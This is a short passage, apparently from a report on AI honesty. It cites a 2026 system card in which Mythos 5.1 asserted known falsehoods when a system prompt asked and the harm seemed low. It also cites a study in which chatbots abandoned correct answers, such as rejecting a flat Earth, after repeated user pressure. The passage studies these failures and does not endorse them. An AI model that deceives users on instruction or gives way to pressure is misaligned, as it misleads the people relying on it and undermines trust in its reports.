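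Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false if it was asked to in a system prompt and the harm seemed low. This related weakness is deference to the developer who writes the system prompt, and a model could show it while still correcting ordinary users.

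Repeated pressure is a harder test than a single challenge like that of Blank and colleagues, which would miss a model that holds out once and yields on the third attempt. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University in which chatbots at first rejected obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, but gave in after a few more turns. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, so its results may overstate the problem in the newest models.
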